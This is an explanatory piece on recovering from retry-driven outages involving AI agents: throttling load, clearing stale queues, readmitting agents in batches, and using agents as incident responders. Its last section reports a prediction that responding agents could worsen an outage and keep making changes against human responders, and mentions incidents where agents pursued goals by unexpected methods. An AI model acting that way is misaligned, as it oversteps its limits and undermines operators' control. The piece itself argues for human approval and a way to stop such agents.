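The first cut in load should be large. On 26 August a burst of events overloaded a database behind GitHub Actions, and engineers first set the throttling limits slightly too high to protect it. Switching to a spare database helped only briefly. Full recovery took nearly three hours, and engineers had to raise the limits slowly by hand.

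A moderate cut in traffic clears the queue slowly. The search service's 1,000 agents send 92 attempts a second when every attempt times out. If the operator pauses 500 of them, the rest still send 46 a second, only four below capacity, so a queue of 2,760 attempts takes about twelve minutes to clear. Pausing 900 clears the same queue in just over a minute.

The safe limit also depends on where the operator applies it. A limit at the service's entrance covers both first attempts and retries, so it works as long as it is well below capacity. A limit on new calls further up has to allow for the retries each call can generate. With nine attempts per call, the search service could safely take only about 5.5 new calls a second until the retries stop.

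A refusal works only if clients don't respond by sending another request. GitHub's 403 worked on VS Code. On 5 May, however, GitHub's own software hit a limit while creating virtual machines and didn't back off, because its backoff rule didn't cover the response code it received. Servers can also send the wrong code. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 2 June its servers mistakenly answered requests from Codex, its coding agent, with 429, the code for too many requests. Operators should therefore check, before an outage, how each client reacts to each refusal. Pausing the agents' harness works regardless of how clients react to refusals.

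While the load is down, engineers should also switch off automation that removes capacity, as AWS did with its failover, and pause deployments. They should look for the source of the repeated work, because throttling limits that work without removing its cause. On 17 August, GitHub's engineers needed a code change to reduce the gateway's retries. Hochstein observes that responders can use only the tools they already have. A switch that turns off retries immediately would be worth building in advance.

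### Discarding stale work

Restarting the lease manager's machines helped because it threw away queues full of attempts that would have timed out anyway. Removing only the attempts whose clients have stopped waiting may not be enough. In the search example, clients wait 30 seconds and send 92 attempts a second, so 2,760 attempts in the queue still have a client waiting. These take 55 seconds to serve, so a new attempt at the end of the queue would time out. Zhang and Wang's server stayed stuck for much the same reason, even though it cancelled abandoned requests. The operator has to either empty the whole queue or serve the newest attempts first, and keep the load low while clients come back.

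Some queued work has no client that will resend it. After the outage of 6 August, GitHub could not replay some of the events that should have started jobs, so developers had to push a new commit or rerun the job themselves. Such work should be stored until the service has room for it. AWS did this for one of its services in October 2025, holding back background tasks so that calls with someone waiting could go first, and later working through the whole backlog. If queued attempts could have sent a payment or a message, the operator also needs a record of them, because some may have taken effect before the queue was emptied.

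Restarts carry a risk because they also clear caches, which temporarily reduces a language-model server's capacity. AWS restarted its machines selectively, which is a sensible precaution.

### Letting agents back in

Readmitting load often takes longer than breaking the loop. AWS's lease manager recovered 74 minutes after engineers began to throttle it, but they took another eight hours to remove the last throttles on EC2. This was partly because the recovered system passed its delayed work to the next one. Before raising a limit, an operator should check that downstream services can also handle the load.

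For the 1,000 agents in the example, a reasonable batch is 125. Their 500 simultaneous calls take ten seconds to complete, well within the 30-second deadline. The operator then waits a minute for any retries to appear, and releases the next batch if attempts per call are near normal and the queue is short. All the agents are back in about eight minutes. If the queue grows after a batch is released, the operator immediately pauses that batch again.

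An agent paused for hours also has old information in its conversation, including the errors it read before the pause. The harness should tell it that the tool works again, since agents may otherwise leave a recovered service idle, as some did in Ezaki and colleagues' simulation. The harness should also have the agent check the current state of anything it was about to change. No one has published a test of any of this with live agents. The batch size and the pause come from arithmetic, so an operator should try them on a private copy first.

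A rehearsal would help most where nobody has written a recovery procedure. AWS's engineers lost almost two hours partly because they had no procedure to follow and were afraid of making things worse. AWS has since promised to test how the lease manager recovers, and to limit incoming work more tightly as the queue grows.

### Agents as incident responders

Some engineers want agents to do this work. Boris Tane, who has founded a company based on the idea, argues that agents should respond to alerts first and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to succeed in many cases. He worries about a complicated outage in which the agents try to help and make matters worse before any person is involved. People would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done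 since, and might find themselves working against agents that were still making changes.

This is a prediction, and Hochstein cites no outage in which it has happened. He bases it partly on security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals by unexpected methods.

His worry is plausible because simpler automation and people under pressure did similar damage in the outages above. AWS's failover removed healthy machines until engineers disabled it, and one of GitHub's repairs on 6 August left some runners offline until people recovered them by hand. The usual remedies also suit metastable failures poorly. Restarting a service, rolling back a change or rerunning failed jobs works for most faults, but each of these steps can add load or remove capacity.

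Speed is the best argument on Tane's side, because a queue grows while people are still joining the call, and an agent could throttle traffic within seconds. An operator could get much of that benefit by letting responding agents reduce load within fixed limits, but requiring a person to approve restarts, rollbacks and failovers. People also need a way to stop all the responding agents at once. These agents should not depend on a single model provider or on the service they are trying to repair. On the morning of 3 September, an agent that could use only Claude or Grok might have been unable to respond.
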